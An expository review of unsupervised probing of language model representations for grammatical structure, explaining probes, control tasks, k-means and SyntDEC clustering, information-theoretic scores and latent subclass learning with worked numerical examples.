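# Probing language models for logical and grammatical structure without labelled data

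## Probes, labels and the kinds of structure at issue

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict words from the words around them. To make each prediction, it turns every word into a long list of numbers. Probing is the study of what information those numbers contain, particularly whether they correspond to categories that linguists and logicians already use, such as noun, subject or negation, although nobody taught the model these categories. Probing experiments usually need examples that people have labelled with the right answers. Unsupervised probing tries to do without these labels, and much of the difficulty is in noticing where an experiment still depends on them.

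### Representations and probes

A vector is a list of numbers, and the vector that a model computes for a word or a text at a given layer is called a representation. A layer is one stage of the model's computation. The bottom of the model looks up each word in a fixed table, so "love" starts with the same vector in every sentence. Each layer above computes new vectors from the ones below it and mixes in information from the neighbouring words. After a few layers, the vector for "love" in "love is blind" differs from the one in "they love cheese". BERT, a 2018 Google model used in much probing work, has 12 layers in its smaller version, each of which produces 768 numbers per word. A word in a sentence therefore has 12 representations, and a finding about one layer may not hold for the next.

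The standard exercise is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) illustrates why this takes context with the word "love", which can be a noun or a verb depending on the rest of the sentence. To build a supervised probe, a researcher starts with text in which annotators have tagged every word with its part of speech. The annotator's tag is the word's gold label. The Penn Treebank, a large collection of English sentences, uses 45 tags. The researcher runs the sentences through the language model without changing the model's parameters, and keeps the vector h of each word at one layer.

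The probe is a small classifier. In its simplest, linear form, it computes Ah + b, where A is a table of adjustable weights with one row per tag and b is a list of 45 adjustable numbers. This gives each tag a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts A and b until the gold tags get high probabilities. The researcher then counts how often the most probable tag is correct on sentences not used in training.

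Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used about 40,000 sentences to train a linear probe to predict parts of speech from the first layer of ELMo, a two-layer model from 2018. The probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly. Manning, in *Part-of-Speech Tagging from 97% to 100%*, put the accuracy of English taggers, programs built only for this task, at about 97.3%. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, writes that researchers customarily infer from a classifier's good performance that the model has learned something relevant to the property. By that reasoning, ELMo has learned something relevant to parts of speech.

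### What counts as structure

Word classes such as noun and verb are the simplest case, because they belong to single words. A dependency links a word to the one it depends on, its head, and has a name such as "subject" or "direct object". "Love" is a noun in both "love is blind" and "greed can blind love", but it is the subject in the first and the direct object in the second. Treebanks, which are collections of annotated text, usually record both word classes and dependencies. *Meet UD_Czech-PDTC* (2026) describes the scheme of Universal Dependencies, an open project that annotates many languages in one format. Every word gets a base form, a part-of-speech tag and a set of grammatical features, and labelled dependencies connect the words.

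A type is a category that determines what an expression can combine with. Formal semantics starts from two basic types, individuals and truth values, and builds the others from them. "Anna" stands for an individual. "Sleeps" takes one individual and yields a truth value, whereas "admires" needs two individuals to yield one. The two words therefore differ in type, although both are verbs.

Negation reverses a statement's truth value, but its effect on a sentence's meaning depends on what it applies to. "Not every guest left" and "no guest left" both contain a negative word, but the first means that at least one guest stayed and the second means that all of them did. A vector that encodes only the presence of a negative word therefore does not represent logical negation.

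Forms of inference are even less visible in the wording. "If it rains, the match is off; it rains; so the match is off" can have the same form as an argument about a fuse and a lamp, even if the two share no nouns. Swapping its second premise and its conclusion makes the argument invalid, though nearly all the words stay the same. Anyone looking for logical form inside a model therefore has to separate it from subject matter.

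### Why the labels may be missing

Labels often don't exist. Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks* lists 339 treebanks in 186 languages for the November 2025 release, up from 10 languages in January 2015. Ethnologue's *How many languages are there in the world?* counts 7,164 languages in use. The ratio is about 2.6%, but the true share is lower because the project also annotates dead languages such as Latin. No resource of comparable breadth exists for types and forms of inference. Belinkov notes that a probing study must choose its property in advance, which limits it to existing annotations, often in English and for only a few properties.

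In other cases labels exist, but linguists disagree about them. In "in the garden", Universal Dependencies makes the content word "garden" the head and "in" its dependent. A rival scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies, makes the function word "in" the head. *Swap distance minimization shapes the order of subject, object and verb* (2026) treats the two as competing criteria and runs its counts under both. A probe that reproduced one scheme perfectly would score lower under the other, even if it had analysed every sentence correctly by the first. Linguists also disagree about word classes. Haspelmath (2023), in *Word class universals and language-particular analysis*, argues that the question whether all languages distinguish word classes cannot be answered. This doesn't undermine the noun labels within an English treebank, but it makes it doubtful that "noun" is the same target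 in an English treebank and a Tagalog one.

A model may also sort words by categories for which people have no name. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that humans and machines categorise the world differently. Their best evidence is that researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This does not show whether language models have similarly unfamiliar categories for grammar. If they do, a supervised probe could never find them, because its 45 possible outputs all came from the annotators.

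### Why a high score proves little

A probe that can identify a word from its vector could score well by memorising the word's usual tag, even if the vectors held no grammar, because "the" is always a determiner and "walked" is nearly always a verb. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks to measure how well a probe can do this way. They assigned each word form, meaning a word as spelled regardless of context, one of the 45 tags at random, with the same frequencies as the real tags. Every occurrence of the form then received that tag. Since these labels contain no grammar, the probe can only memorise each form's tag, and it has to guess on forms absent from training. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

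| Probe and representation | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

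A hidden layer is an intermediate stage that lets a probe draw curved boundaries between tags, while a linear probe can draw only flat ones. Adding one with 1,000 units raised the probe's accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real tags and by more than twenty points on the meaningless ones. For dependencies, Hewitt and Liang arbitrarily assigned each word form to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate at following these rules (93.0%) than at finding real heads (92.3%). ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy than its second but lower selectivity, perhaps because the first layer is closer to the spelling and makes words easier to recognise. An untrained network, which has learned nothing about context, comes within a point of both layers' accuracy.

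A probe that memorises words can still do well on new sentences, because the same words appear in the training and test sets. Ordinary overfitting is different because any held-out test exposes it. For example, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports that of 591 probes that fitted their training data, 426 failed almost completely on new examples. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count letters, prevents memorised words from helping by using different word forms in its training and test sets.

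Selectivity has its own weaknesses. It assumes that a probe's success on random labels comes from the probe alone, but *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the same probes read a model with random weights, so the representation contributes as well. Pimentel and colleagues reject the distinction between learning a task and finding the structure it needs, arguing that the two are the same in terms of information. The method also fits single words best, because it attaches random labels to word forms, which an inference doesn't have. Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, built a control task for tagging in six languages and found positive selectivity at every layer for all of them except Igbo, but for multi-word names and news topics they had to use untrained networks as the comparison instead.

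Researchers have since adapted the idea. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which probes models as they reason step by step, assigns random labels to positions in the chain of reasoning. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles the training labels, and separately trains a classifier on short strings of letters from the text to see how much it predicts without the language model.

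There are two reasons besides memorising to doubt a probe's results. In *DIRECTPROBE*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) repeatedly trained the same classifier on the meanings of prepositions, and its accuracy varied by as much as 8% between runs. A probe may also detect a property that the model never uses. Belinkov reviews experiments that erased parts of speech or dependencies from the vectors and then measured how well the model still predicted words. A high probe score for a property did not guarantee that erasing it would make the predictions much worse.

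### Where labels enter a study

Researchers can use labels to train a probe, choose its settings, name what it detects, and score the result. They may call a study unsupervised because they trained the probe without labels, even if they used labels freely in the other three steps.

Training is the most obvious place for labels to enter a method, but a method can use them even if it trains no classifier. Zhou and Srikumar's method, for example, starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the two nearest groups, provided that they have the same gold label and the merged region does not overlap a group with a different label. A method can also be supervised without human annotators. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a model trained on small programs that steer a robot around a grid, and probed it for the robot's position and surroundings midway through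 a program. Running the program gives the right answers, so nobody had to annotate anything, but the probe was still trained on those answers.

Settings are easier to overlook. They include the layer, the size of the probe, the number of clusters and the moment at which training stops. The clearest measurement of their effect comes from a neighbouring field, unsupervised parsing, in which a program learns to divide sentences into nested phrases without seeing any correct division. *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing* (Shi, Livescu and Gimpel, 2020) compared such parsers under different ways of choosing settings. One of them, ON-LSTM, scored 39.0 out of 100 for agreement with the correct phrases when its settings were chosen using unlabelled text, 51.5 when they were chosen using 15 labelled sentences, and 52.0 with 1,700. The parser never trained on the 15 sentences,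 which were used only to choose among versions of it. Two other parsers gained one or two points from labelled sentences, and a fourth gained nothing.

Once a method has produced groups, someone has to name them. An algorithm returns "cluster 7", and a person either inspects its members and calls it "past-tense verbs" or counts their gold labels and uses the most common one. A familiar name can suggest a closer match to a human concept than really exists. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim discuss the "sentiment neuron", a single unit that tracked whether a text was favourable. They suspect that it differs from human sentiment in systematic ways that the name hides.

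Scoring a method's finished output against gold labels is harmless only if the score doesn't affect any choices about the method. A researcher who tries twelve layers and reports the one that agrees best with the treebank has used the gold labels to choose a setting. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Shi and colleagues point out, an unsupervised parser may produce good analyses that conflict with the treebank's conventions.

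### Grouping points with k-means

Many methods that train without labels begin by clustering, which groups representations that lie close to one another. A standard method is k-means, in which the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm picks k starting centres, assigns each representation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of the representations assigned to it, and repeats the last two steps until no representation changes cluster.

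Take six points in a plane, k = 2, and a poor start with the two centres on A and B.

| Point | Coordinates | Cluster after round 1 | Cluster after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| C | (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| D | (6, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| E | (7, 5) | 2 | 2 |
| F | (6, 6) | 2 | 2 |

In the first round, C is nearer to A, while D, E and F are slightly nearer to B. The first centre therefore moves to the average of A and C, which is (1, 1.5), and the second to the average of the other four points, (5.25, 4.25). B is now much closer to the first centre, so it joins that cluster. The centres move to about (1.33, 1.33) and (6.33, 5.33), a third round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops. It always stops, because neither step can increase the sum of the squared distances between points and their centres, and there are only finitely many ways to divide the points.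 However, it may not find the best division, and a different random start can produce different clusters.

The arithmetic is the same for word vectors in 768 dimensions, and nothing in it refers to grammar. The algorithm groups words by whatever spreads the points out most, which may be word class but may equally be topic or word frequency. The researcher also has to choose k, and setting it to 45 because the Penn Treebank has 45 tags introduces the annotators' scheme even if no gold labels are used.

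### Entropy and mutual information

To say how well clusters match word classes, or how much any one thing reveals about another, researchers often use two quantities from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. If T is the word class of a randomly chosen word and p(t) the probability of class t, then

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

in bits. With nouns and verbs equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If 80% of the words were nouns it would be 0.72 bits, because a guess of "noun" would usually be right.

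Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another. For the word class T and the cluster C it is

I(T; C) = H(T) − H(T | C),

where H(T | C) is the uncertainty about the class that remains, on average, once the cluster is known. Suppose that an algorithm has sorted a set of nouns and verbs into two clusters, with these shares of all the words:

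| | Noun | Verb | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cluster 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Without knowing a word's cluster, the uncertainty about whether it is a noun or a verb is 1 bit. Cluster 1 contains 0.5 of the words, and 0.4 are nouns, so 80% of the cluster is nouns and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits. By symmetry, the same is true of cluster 2. The mutual information is therefore about 1 − 0.72 = 0.28 bits, or 28% of the available information. Calling cluster 1 "nouns" and cluster 2 "verbs" would be right for 80% of the words in the same table. That figure is higher partly because blind guessing would already be right half the time, even though its mutual information is zero.

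Mutual information can be computed without naming the clusters, since swapping the two rows does not change the result. But filling in the columns requires knowing which words are nouns. The formula works for any pair of variables, including two taken from unlabelled text, such as a word and its neighbour.

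## Sorting word vectors into parts of speech by clustering

The most direct way to look for word classes without labels is to cluster the vectors of many words and check whether the clusters match parts of speech such as nouns and verbs. Gupta, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this with a method called SyntDEC in *Deep Clustering of Text Representations for Supervision-Free Probing of Syntax*. The language models they studied are now old, but the method is still a clear example of how such a probe works and where it depends on gold labels.

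Gupta and colleagues took vectors from English BERT and multilingual BERT and averaged each word's vectors over all the layers. Plain k-means clustered these averages poorly. They suspected that 768 dimensions were too many, so their method, SyntDEC, compresses the vectors and clusters them at the same time.

### How SyntDEC works

The first stage trains an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder turns a word's vector x into a short vector z of 75 numbers, and the decoder turns z back into a full-length vector x′. Training minimises the reconstruction loss

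L_rec = Σ ‖x − x′‖²,

summed over all the words in the text. Since 75 numbers cannot hold everything, the encoder learns to keep what accounts for most of the differences between words.

K-means then places a first set of centres μ among the short vectors. From this point on, a word no longer belongs to just one cluster. Word i belongs to cluster j to the degree

q_ij = (1 + ‖z_i − μ_j‖²)⁻¹ / Σ_k (1 + ‖z_i − μ_k‖²)⁻¹.

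Suppose there are two clusters, and the squared distances from a word to their centres are 1 and 3. The two terms are 1/2 and 1/4, so the word's degree of membership is 2/3 in the nearer cluster and 1/3 in the other.

A supervised method would now compare these numbers with the right answer. SyntDEC has no right answer, so it makes a target by exaggerating the current memberships:

p_ij = (q_ij² / n_j) / Σ_k (q_ik² / n_k), where n_j = Σ_i q_ij.

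Squaring 2/3 and 1/3 gives 4/9 and 1/9. Each square is then divided by n_j, the total membership of cluster j, which reduces large clusters' share of the target. If the clusters are equally large, the target is 0.8 and 0.2, which favours the nearer cluster more strongly than 2/3 and 1/3 did. If the nearer cluster were twice as large as the other, the target would be 2/3 and 1/3 again, and the word would not be pulled towards either cluster.

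Training then changes the encoder and the centres so that the memberships approach the targets. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

L_KL = Σ_i Σ_j p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij),

which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. SyntDEC keeps recomputing the targets as it trains, and the words gather more and more tightly around the centres.

On its own, this loss has a useless solution. Suppose the encoder gave all N words the same short vector. Every word would then have the same memberships q_j, and n_j would be N·q_j. The target would be proportional to q_j² / (N·q_j), and so to q_j itself. Targets and memberships would agree perfectly, with a loss of zero. Gupta and colleagues found that training easily ended this way, with all the words in one cluster. They therefore kept the reconstruction loss in the second stage and minimised

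L_total = L_KL + λ L_rec, with λ = 5.

The decoder cannot rebuild different words from identical short vectors, so a collapse now makes the second term large.

Dividing by n_j may make parts of speech harder to find, because word classes differ greatly in size. *Why doesn't EM find good HMM POS-taggers?* (Johnson, 2007) found that a hidden Markov model trained without labels spread words roughly evenly over its classes, whereas the real tags are very uneven. A method that penalizes large clusters is likely to have the same problem, splitting nouns into several clusters and merging the rare classes.

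### Scoring clusters against gold tags

Counting tokens helps measure how well clusters match word classes. A token is one occurrence of a word in a text. "Dogs bark, cats sleep, birds sing, fish swim, horses run" has ten tokens, five nouns and five verbs.

Many-to-one accuracy gives each cluster its commonest gold tag and counts the share of tokens that this gets right. Any number of clusters may receive the same tag. One-to-one accuracy lets each tag name only one cluster, chooses the pairing that gets the most tokens right, and counts the tokens in any leftover cluster as errors. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, proposed a score based on entropy. With T for the tag and C for the cluster, it combines homogeneity h and completeness c:

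h = I(T; C) / H(T), c = I(T; C) / H(C), V = 2hc / (h + c).

Homogeneity is 1 when no cluster mixes tags, and completeness is 1 when no tag is spread over several clusters. For the ten tokens, the three scores are as follows, in percent:

| Clustering | Many-to-one | One-to-one | V-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens together | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Two clusters, each with four tokens of one class and one of the other | 80 | 80 | 28 |
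| Nouns in one cluster, verbs in another | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nouns split 3 and 2, verbs split 3 and 2 | 100 | 60 | 67 |
| Every token its own cluster | 100 | 20 | 46 |

The last clustering puts each token in its own cluster, so it gives no information about parts of speech. Its many-to-one accuracy is still perfect, because a cluster with one token cannot mix tags. One-to-one accuracy falls to 20%, since only one noun and one verb can count as right. Homogeneity is 1, but the entropy of ten equal clusters is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so completeness is 1/3.32 ≈ 0.30 and the V-measure is 0.46. That is well above the 0.28 for two clusters that are mostly right, so the V-measure also rewards splitting, though less than many-to-one accuracy does.

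Scores are therefore comparable only between methods that produce the same number of clusters, and even then the choice of score matters. On English text with 12 tags, SyntDEC's many-to-one accuracy averaged 76.5%, whereas Gupta and colleagues report its one-to-one accuracy as 65.9%. Christodoulopoulos, Goldwater and Steedman (2010) complained in *Two Decades of Unsupervised POS induction* that researchers agreed so little on evaluation that their methods were hard to compare.

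### Results on 45 tags and in other languages

The main test used the roughly one million words of the Penn Treebank, with 45 clusters to match its 45 tags. Gupta and colleagues ran each of their own methods ten times with different random choices, and took the figures for rival methods from earlier papers. The number after ± is the spread between runs.

| Method | Many-to-one (%) | V-measure (%) |
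|---|---|---|
| K-means on multilingual BERT | 72.4 ± 2.9 | not given |
| Autoencoder, then clustering | 75.3 ± 1.4 | 69.9 ± 0.9 |
| SyntDEC | 77.6 ± 1.5 | 72.5 ± 0.9 |
| SyntDEC with word endings | 79.5 ± 0.9 | 73.9 ± 0.7 |
| Best method that gives each word form a single tag | 80.2 ± 0.7 | 72.1 ± 0.4 |
| Best specialised method | 80.8 ± 1.3 | 74.1 ± 0.7 |

Compression alone gained about three points over k-means, and training for tight clusters gained two more. SyntDEC's five-point lead over k-means is too large to be due to chance over ten runs, although a good run of k-means comes close to a poor run of SyntDEC. The best specialised method, which He, Neubig and Berg-Kirkpatrick designed in 2018 for finding parts of speech, did better than both. SyntDEC's improvements over k-means were mostly in telling singular from plural nouns and in handling numerals and personal pronouns. It still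 confused different verb forms.

The version with word endings adds a vector for each word's last three letters. Endings such as "-ing" are useful for English grammar, but the gain in the table depends on the number of letters used. With one or two letters, the scores were 77.9% and 77.4%, about the same as with none. The only way to tell that three is the right number is to compare the results with the gold tags.

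Gupta and colleagues also tested SyntDEC on ten languages with a simpler set of 12 tags. It averaged 75.7% many-to-one, compared with 71.4% for an earlier method that sorts words by maximising mutual information. They then learned the clusters from English alone and used them to sort words in the other languages. The average fell only to 73.9%, and the English clusters did slightly better on French and Italian than clusters learned from those languages. This is the best evidence in the study that the clusters reflect grammar, because most of these languages share few word forms with English. Some of the agreement must come from numerals, punctuation and names, which often look the same across languages.

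### Why a supervised probe ranks the layers differently

Gupta and colleagues used SyntDEC to ask which layers hold grammatical information, and compared the answer with that of a supervised probe. They started from the bottom layer, added one layer at a time, and recorded the gain in score Δ_l from adding layer l. The "expected layer" is the average layer number weighted by these gains:

E = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l.

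For parts of speech, the published scores work out at about 4.0 for English BERT and 5.4 for multilingual BERT. Both were higher than the supervised probe's scores, and the same was true for labelling phrases instead of words. The exact numbers are uncertain because many of the gains are smaller than the spread between runs.

Scores for individual layers show the difference more clearly. With multilingual BERT, many-to-one accuracy rises from 66.9% at the bottom to 79.2% at layer 5, then drops to 71.9% at layer 12, while the supervised probe continues to do well in the upper layers. The two probes use different metrics, so only their trends across layers are comparable.

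The two probes probably give different results because a supervised probe can learn to use only the few directions that distinguish nouns from verbs. Clustering depends on the distances between whole vectors, so it finds word class only where word class accounts for much of the variation. If this explanation is right, the upper layers still encode parts of speech, but other differences between words have become larger. A low clustering score is therefore poor evidence that a layer lacks grammatical information.

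The same point may help explain why multilingual BERT beat English BERT on English text, 77.8% to 74.4% in their best versions, although the two score about equally under supervised probes. The multilingual vectors could give this result without containing more information about English grammar, if grammar accounts for a larger share of the distances between them.

### What SyntDEC takes from the treebank

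SyntDEC trains without gold tags, but the experiment still relies on the treebank in several ways. Most importantly, Gupta and colleagues assume the number of clusters is known and set it to the number of gold tags. Someone studying a language without annotations would not know whether to use 12 clusters or 45.

Standard methods for choosing the number of clusters from the data don't help much. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, tried the elbow and silhouette methods, which judge how compact and well separated the clusters are, and found neither reliable. Khatir, Kabra and Reddy (2024), in *Aligned at the Start*, avoided fixing a number. They linked each entry in a model's vocabulary to its nearest neighbours and used an algorithm that divides such a network into densely connected communities. But they still had to choose how many neighbours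 to link, and the vectors don't determine which choice gives the right number of categories. For ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, linking 100 neighbours produced 8 communities, 50 produced 1,058, and 6 produced 8,626.

SyntDEC also had to sort constituents, phrases such as "the old dog", into noun phrases, verb phrases and other kinds. It reached 79.6% many-to-one accuracy, but this experiment relied even more on the treebank, whose hand-made analyses supplied the beginning and end of every phrase. The result suggests that multilingual BERT's vectors distinguish kinds of phrases once the phrase boundaries are marked, but it does not show that the boundaries can be found from the vectors.

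Gupta and colleagues also chose SyntDEC's settings on the 45-tag English task and reused them for the other languages and for phrases, so the English score benefits most from gold labels. For the main results, they took the last training step of each run, as a researcher without labels would have to. But they call the comparison of English and multilingual BERT, and all the layer scores, "oracle" results, which normally means using gold labels to pick the best version. The advantage seems small here, since SyntDEC on multilingual BERT has an oracle score of 77.8%, against 77.6% in the main results. Finding that layer 5 was best still required gold tags to score every layer.

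### Why clusters follow word forms

Clusters can match parts of speech quite well without reflecting grammar in context. Each layer of BERT adds its output to what it receives, so all occurrences of "love" keep part of their shared starting vector through the last layer. Suppose a difference in word form adds 9 to the squared distance between two tokens, and a difference in part of speech adds 4. The noun "love" is then at a squared distance of 4 from the verb "love", but 9 from the noun "greed". Any method based on distance will group the two "loves" first, although one is a verb.

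With 45 clusters and thousands of word forms, different forms have to share clusters. But most forms have the same tag in nearly all their occurrences, so a clustering that puts every occurrence of a form in the same cluster can still score well.

The results of Gupta and colleagues support this. Multilingual BERT's bottom layer, where a word's vector does not yet depend on its neighbours, scores 66.9%, compared with 79.2% for the best layer. The method in their table that gives every occurrence of a word form the same tag scores 80.2%, higher than any version of SyntDEC on this task. It must mistag "love" whenever the word appears in its less common role, but such cases are too rare to lower the score much. Scoring only word forms with more than one tag would better test whether the clusters follow grammar.

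Dalvi and colleagues found that clusters of words sharing a string of letters were the most prominent kind in BERT's lowest layer and became rarer in higher layers. They attribute this to the way BERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces. They averaged the vectors of the pieces, so two words with a piece in common had partly the same vector. Khatir and colleagues found something similar in ALBERT's fixed input vectors. Their large communities separated names from other words, and smaller ones separated people from places, but the finest groupings increasingly followed word forms.

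### Clustering first and naming afterwards

Dalvi and colleagues made 1,000 clusters and asked people what each one was, instead of making 45 and comparing them with 45 tags. They drew 250,000 sentences from news text and cut them down to about 210,000 tokens. Their algorithm starts with each token in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds least to the variation within clusters. They stopped at 1,000 because this avoided both very large and very small clusters.

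Three annotators examined 279 of the clusters from BERT's last layer and judged 243 (87.1%) to be meaningful. Some distinctions between clusters were finer than those in any treebank. For example, one cluster held decimal numbers used as percentages and a neighbouring one held those used for amounts of money, but the Penn Treebank gives both the same tag.

The 87.1% does not measure grammar, because a cluster counted as meaningful if its words had anything recognisable in common, including a prefix or a capital letter. People are also good at finding something in common among words, and Dalvi and colleagues report no comparison with random groups of words. The annotators gave the clusters 174 names, of which 152 concerned meaning and only one concerned syntax. This imbalance is weak evidence about BERT, because the instructions told annotators to consider meaning before syntax. The researchers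 had also removed function words such as "the" and "of", along with every word that occurred more than ten times, so a cluster of determiners could not appear.

Dalvi and colleagues compared all 1,000 clusters with existing categories, counting a match when at least 90% of a cluster's tokens had the same label. About 30% of the clusters matched a part-of-speech tag, and 23% matched a pattern of capital letters. When they merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad classes, the share of clusters that matched one rose to 50%. The part-of-speech labels came from a classifier built on BERT and trained on annotated text, so this step was supervised.

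Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, replaced the merging algorithm with k-means, which needed about 14 gigabytes of memory for 906,000 tokens, where the older algorithm had needed 450 gigabytes for 245,000. They made 600 clusters and measured alignment, the share of clusters in which at least 95% of the words belong to one category, and coverage, the share of categories with at least one such cluster. For parts of speech in BERT, alignment was 68.3% and coverage was 75.5%. But they had first trained BERT further on the gold tags, which pushes its upper layers towards those categories. The figures are therefore useful for comparing clustering algorithms, but are weak evidence of what BERT had learned without labels.

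Llama-2 is better evidence because it is a larger model that Hawasly and colleagues did not train on tags. At layer 20, 27.5% of its clusters aligned with a part of speech, and 55.6% of the parts of speech had a cluster. The second figure fell to 28.9% when they left out very rare and very common words. This may be because classes such as determiners consist of a few very common words and disappear with them. Dalvi and colleagues had left out the same kind of words when they studied BERT, which casts doubt on their results too.

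Coverage does not solve the problem of splitting either. If every token were its own cluster, alignment and coverage would both be 100%. The only protection is a rule that a cluster must contain more than five different word forms to count.

### Grammatical neighbourhoods in newer models

More recent studies mostly examine distances between words instead of clustering them. In *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) followed the context-independent input vectors of two models, Pythia and OLMo, through training. They set the distance between two words to 0 if they shared a part of speech and 1 if they did not, and measured how well these distances agreed with those between the vectors. In Pythia, the agreement peaked after about 15% of training and then settled slightly lower. In OLMo, it rose quickly to a similar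 level and continued to rise.

The correlations were low, and Papadimitriou and Prince advise using them only for comparisons, since no single property could explain all the distances. They also could not fully separate grammar from frequency, because function words are usually common. After the early peak, the pairs that moved closest together were rare technical nouns and their plurals. This makes clustering by tag worse, because the Penn Treebank tags singular and plural nouns differently.

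*The Changing Geometry of Grammar* (Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues, 2026) examines how a word's neighbourhood changes from layer to layer in four newer models. It measures how many independent directions the neighbourhood spreads in, and whether the word's nearest neighbour in one layer is still close in another. A classifier given only these measurements distinguished function words from content words with 87.8% accuracy, and picked the right one of seven parts of speech 52.9% of the time. With shuffled measurements, those figures fell to 59.3% and 17.1%. Word class therefore affects the shape of a word's neighbourhood. But the classifier learned from tags that another program had assigned, so this is a supervised probe with unusual inputs.

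Function words changed neighbours most in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, the two models that process text from left to right. In such a model, the vector of "the" never receives information from later words at any layer, so the change must come from the preceding text or from the model's predictions about what follows. Vallisa and colleagues suggest that a determiner can connect with its noun only after the model has processed the noun, but this cannot fully explain the change.

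In their other two models, ModernBERT and BigBird, which read in both directions, the researchers tested what information function words take on from the surrounding text. They took 928 medical abstracts, averaged the vectors of only the determiners, pronouns and prepositions in each, and trained a classifier to predict the medical specialty from these averages. Its accuracy rose steeply around layer 19 and nearly matched that of a classifier using nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. By then, the vector of "the" in a cardiology abstract differs from the vector of "the" in a dermatology abstract in ways that reveal the topic. If multilingual BERT behaves similarly, this would help explain why vectors from its upper layers are harder to sort into parts of speech.

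## Letting a yes-or-no task reveal finer categories

Clustering picks up whatever spreads the vectors out most, which for words is often spelling or topic. Researchers can steer it towards one kind of structure, without listing the categories in advance, by training a probe on a coarser task that those categories would help with. In *Asking without Telling*, Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020) used a method called latent subclass learning to train a probe to decide, for example, whether a phrase is a named entity, which in their data includes people, places, organisations, dates and quantities. To reach its answer, the probe could sort phrases into up to 32 unnamed classes, which the researchers then compared with the entity types that annotators use. They mainly probed two old models, ELMo and the 24-layer version of BERT, but few later studies have tried anything similar.

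### One answer, many classes

The yes-or-no answers still come from human annotation. Michael and colleagues took text in which annotators had marked every entity and its type, deleted the types, and added an equal number of other noun phrases, where possible, as negative examples. They built similar tasks for constituents (is this string of words a phrase?), dependencies (does one of these words depend on the other?) and semantic roles (is this phrase an argument or modifier of this verb?).

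An ordinary yes-or-no probe computes one score for a phrase and turns it into a probability. Latent subclass learning computes a score s_i = W_i x for each of N classes, where x is the phrase's vector after a small hidden layer and W_i is a row of adjustable weights. It combines the scores as

P(yes) = σ(log Σ e^{s_i}) = Σ e^{s_i} / (1 + Σ e^{s_i}),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose there are two classes and a phrase scores 2 in the first and 0 in the second. Then e² + e⁰ ≈ 7.39 + 1 = 8.39, and the probability of "yes" is 8.39/9.39, or about 0.89. The first class accounts for 7.39/8.39, or 88%, of the sum, so the phrase goes into that class.

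A high score in any class is enough for a "yes", and training doesn't specify which class. Ideally, different cues mark a person's name and a date as entities, so the probe uses different classes for them. But it could put every entity in the same class.

To prevent this, Michael and colleagues added two entropy terms to the loss:

L = L_yes/no + α (log N − H(average memberships)) + β (average of H(memberships)).

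The first term is small when the phrases as a whole use all the classes equally. The second is small when each phrase belongs clearly to one class. Both terms are needed. With two phrases and two classes, splitting each phrase evenly between the classes makes the first term zero but doesn't sort the phrases. Putting both phrases entirely in the first class makes the second term zero but leaves only one group. Both terms are zero only when each phrase is entirely in its own class.

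When α = β, minimising the two terms maximises the mutual information between phrases and classes. This objective alone could not determine which phrases belong together, because many different ways of dividing the phrases evenly among the classes score equally well.

### Scoring with B-cubed

Michael and colleagues compared the classes with gold labels using B-cubed, which scores each item separately and averages the results. An item's precision is the share of items in its class that have its gold label, and its recall is the share of items with its gold label that are in its class. Both counts include the item itself. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R, 2PR/(P + R).

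For the earlier example of five nouns and five verbs, the scores are:

| Clustering | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tokens together | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Two clusters, each with four tokens of one class and one of the other | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Every token its own cluster | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

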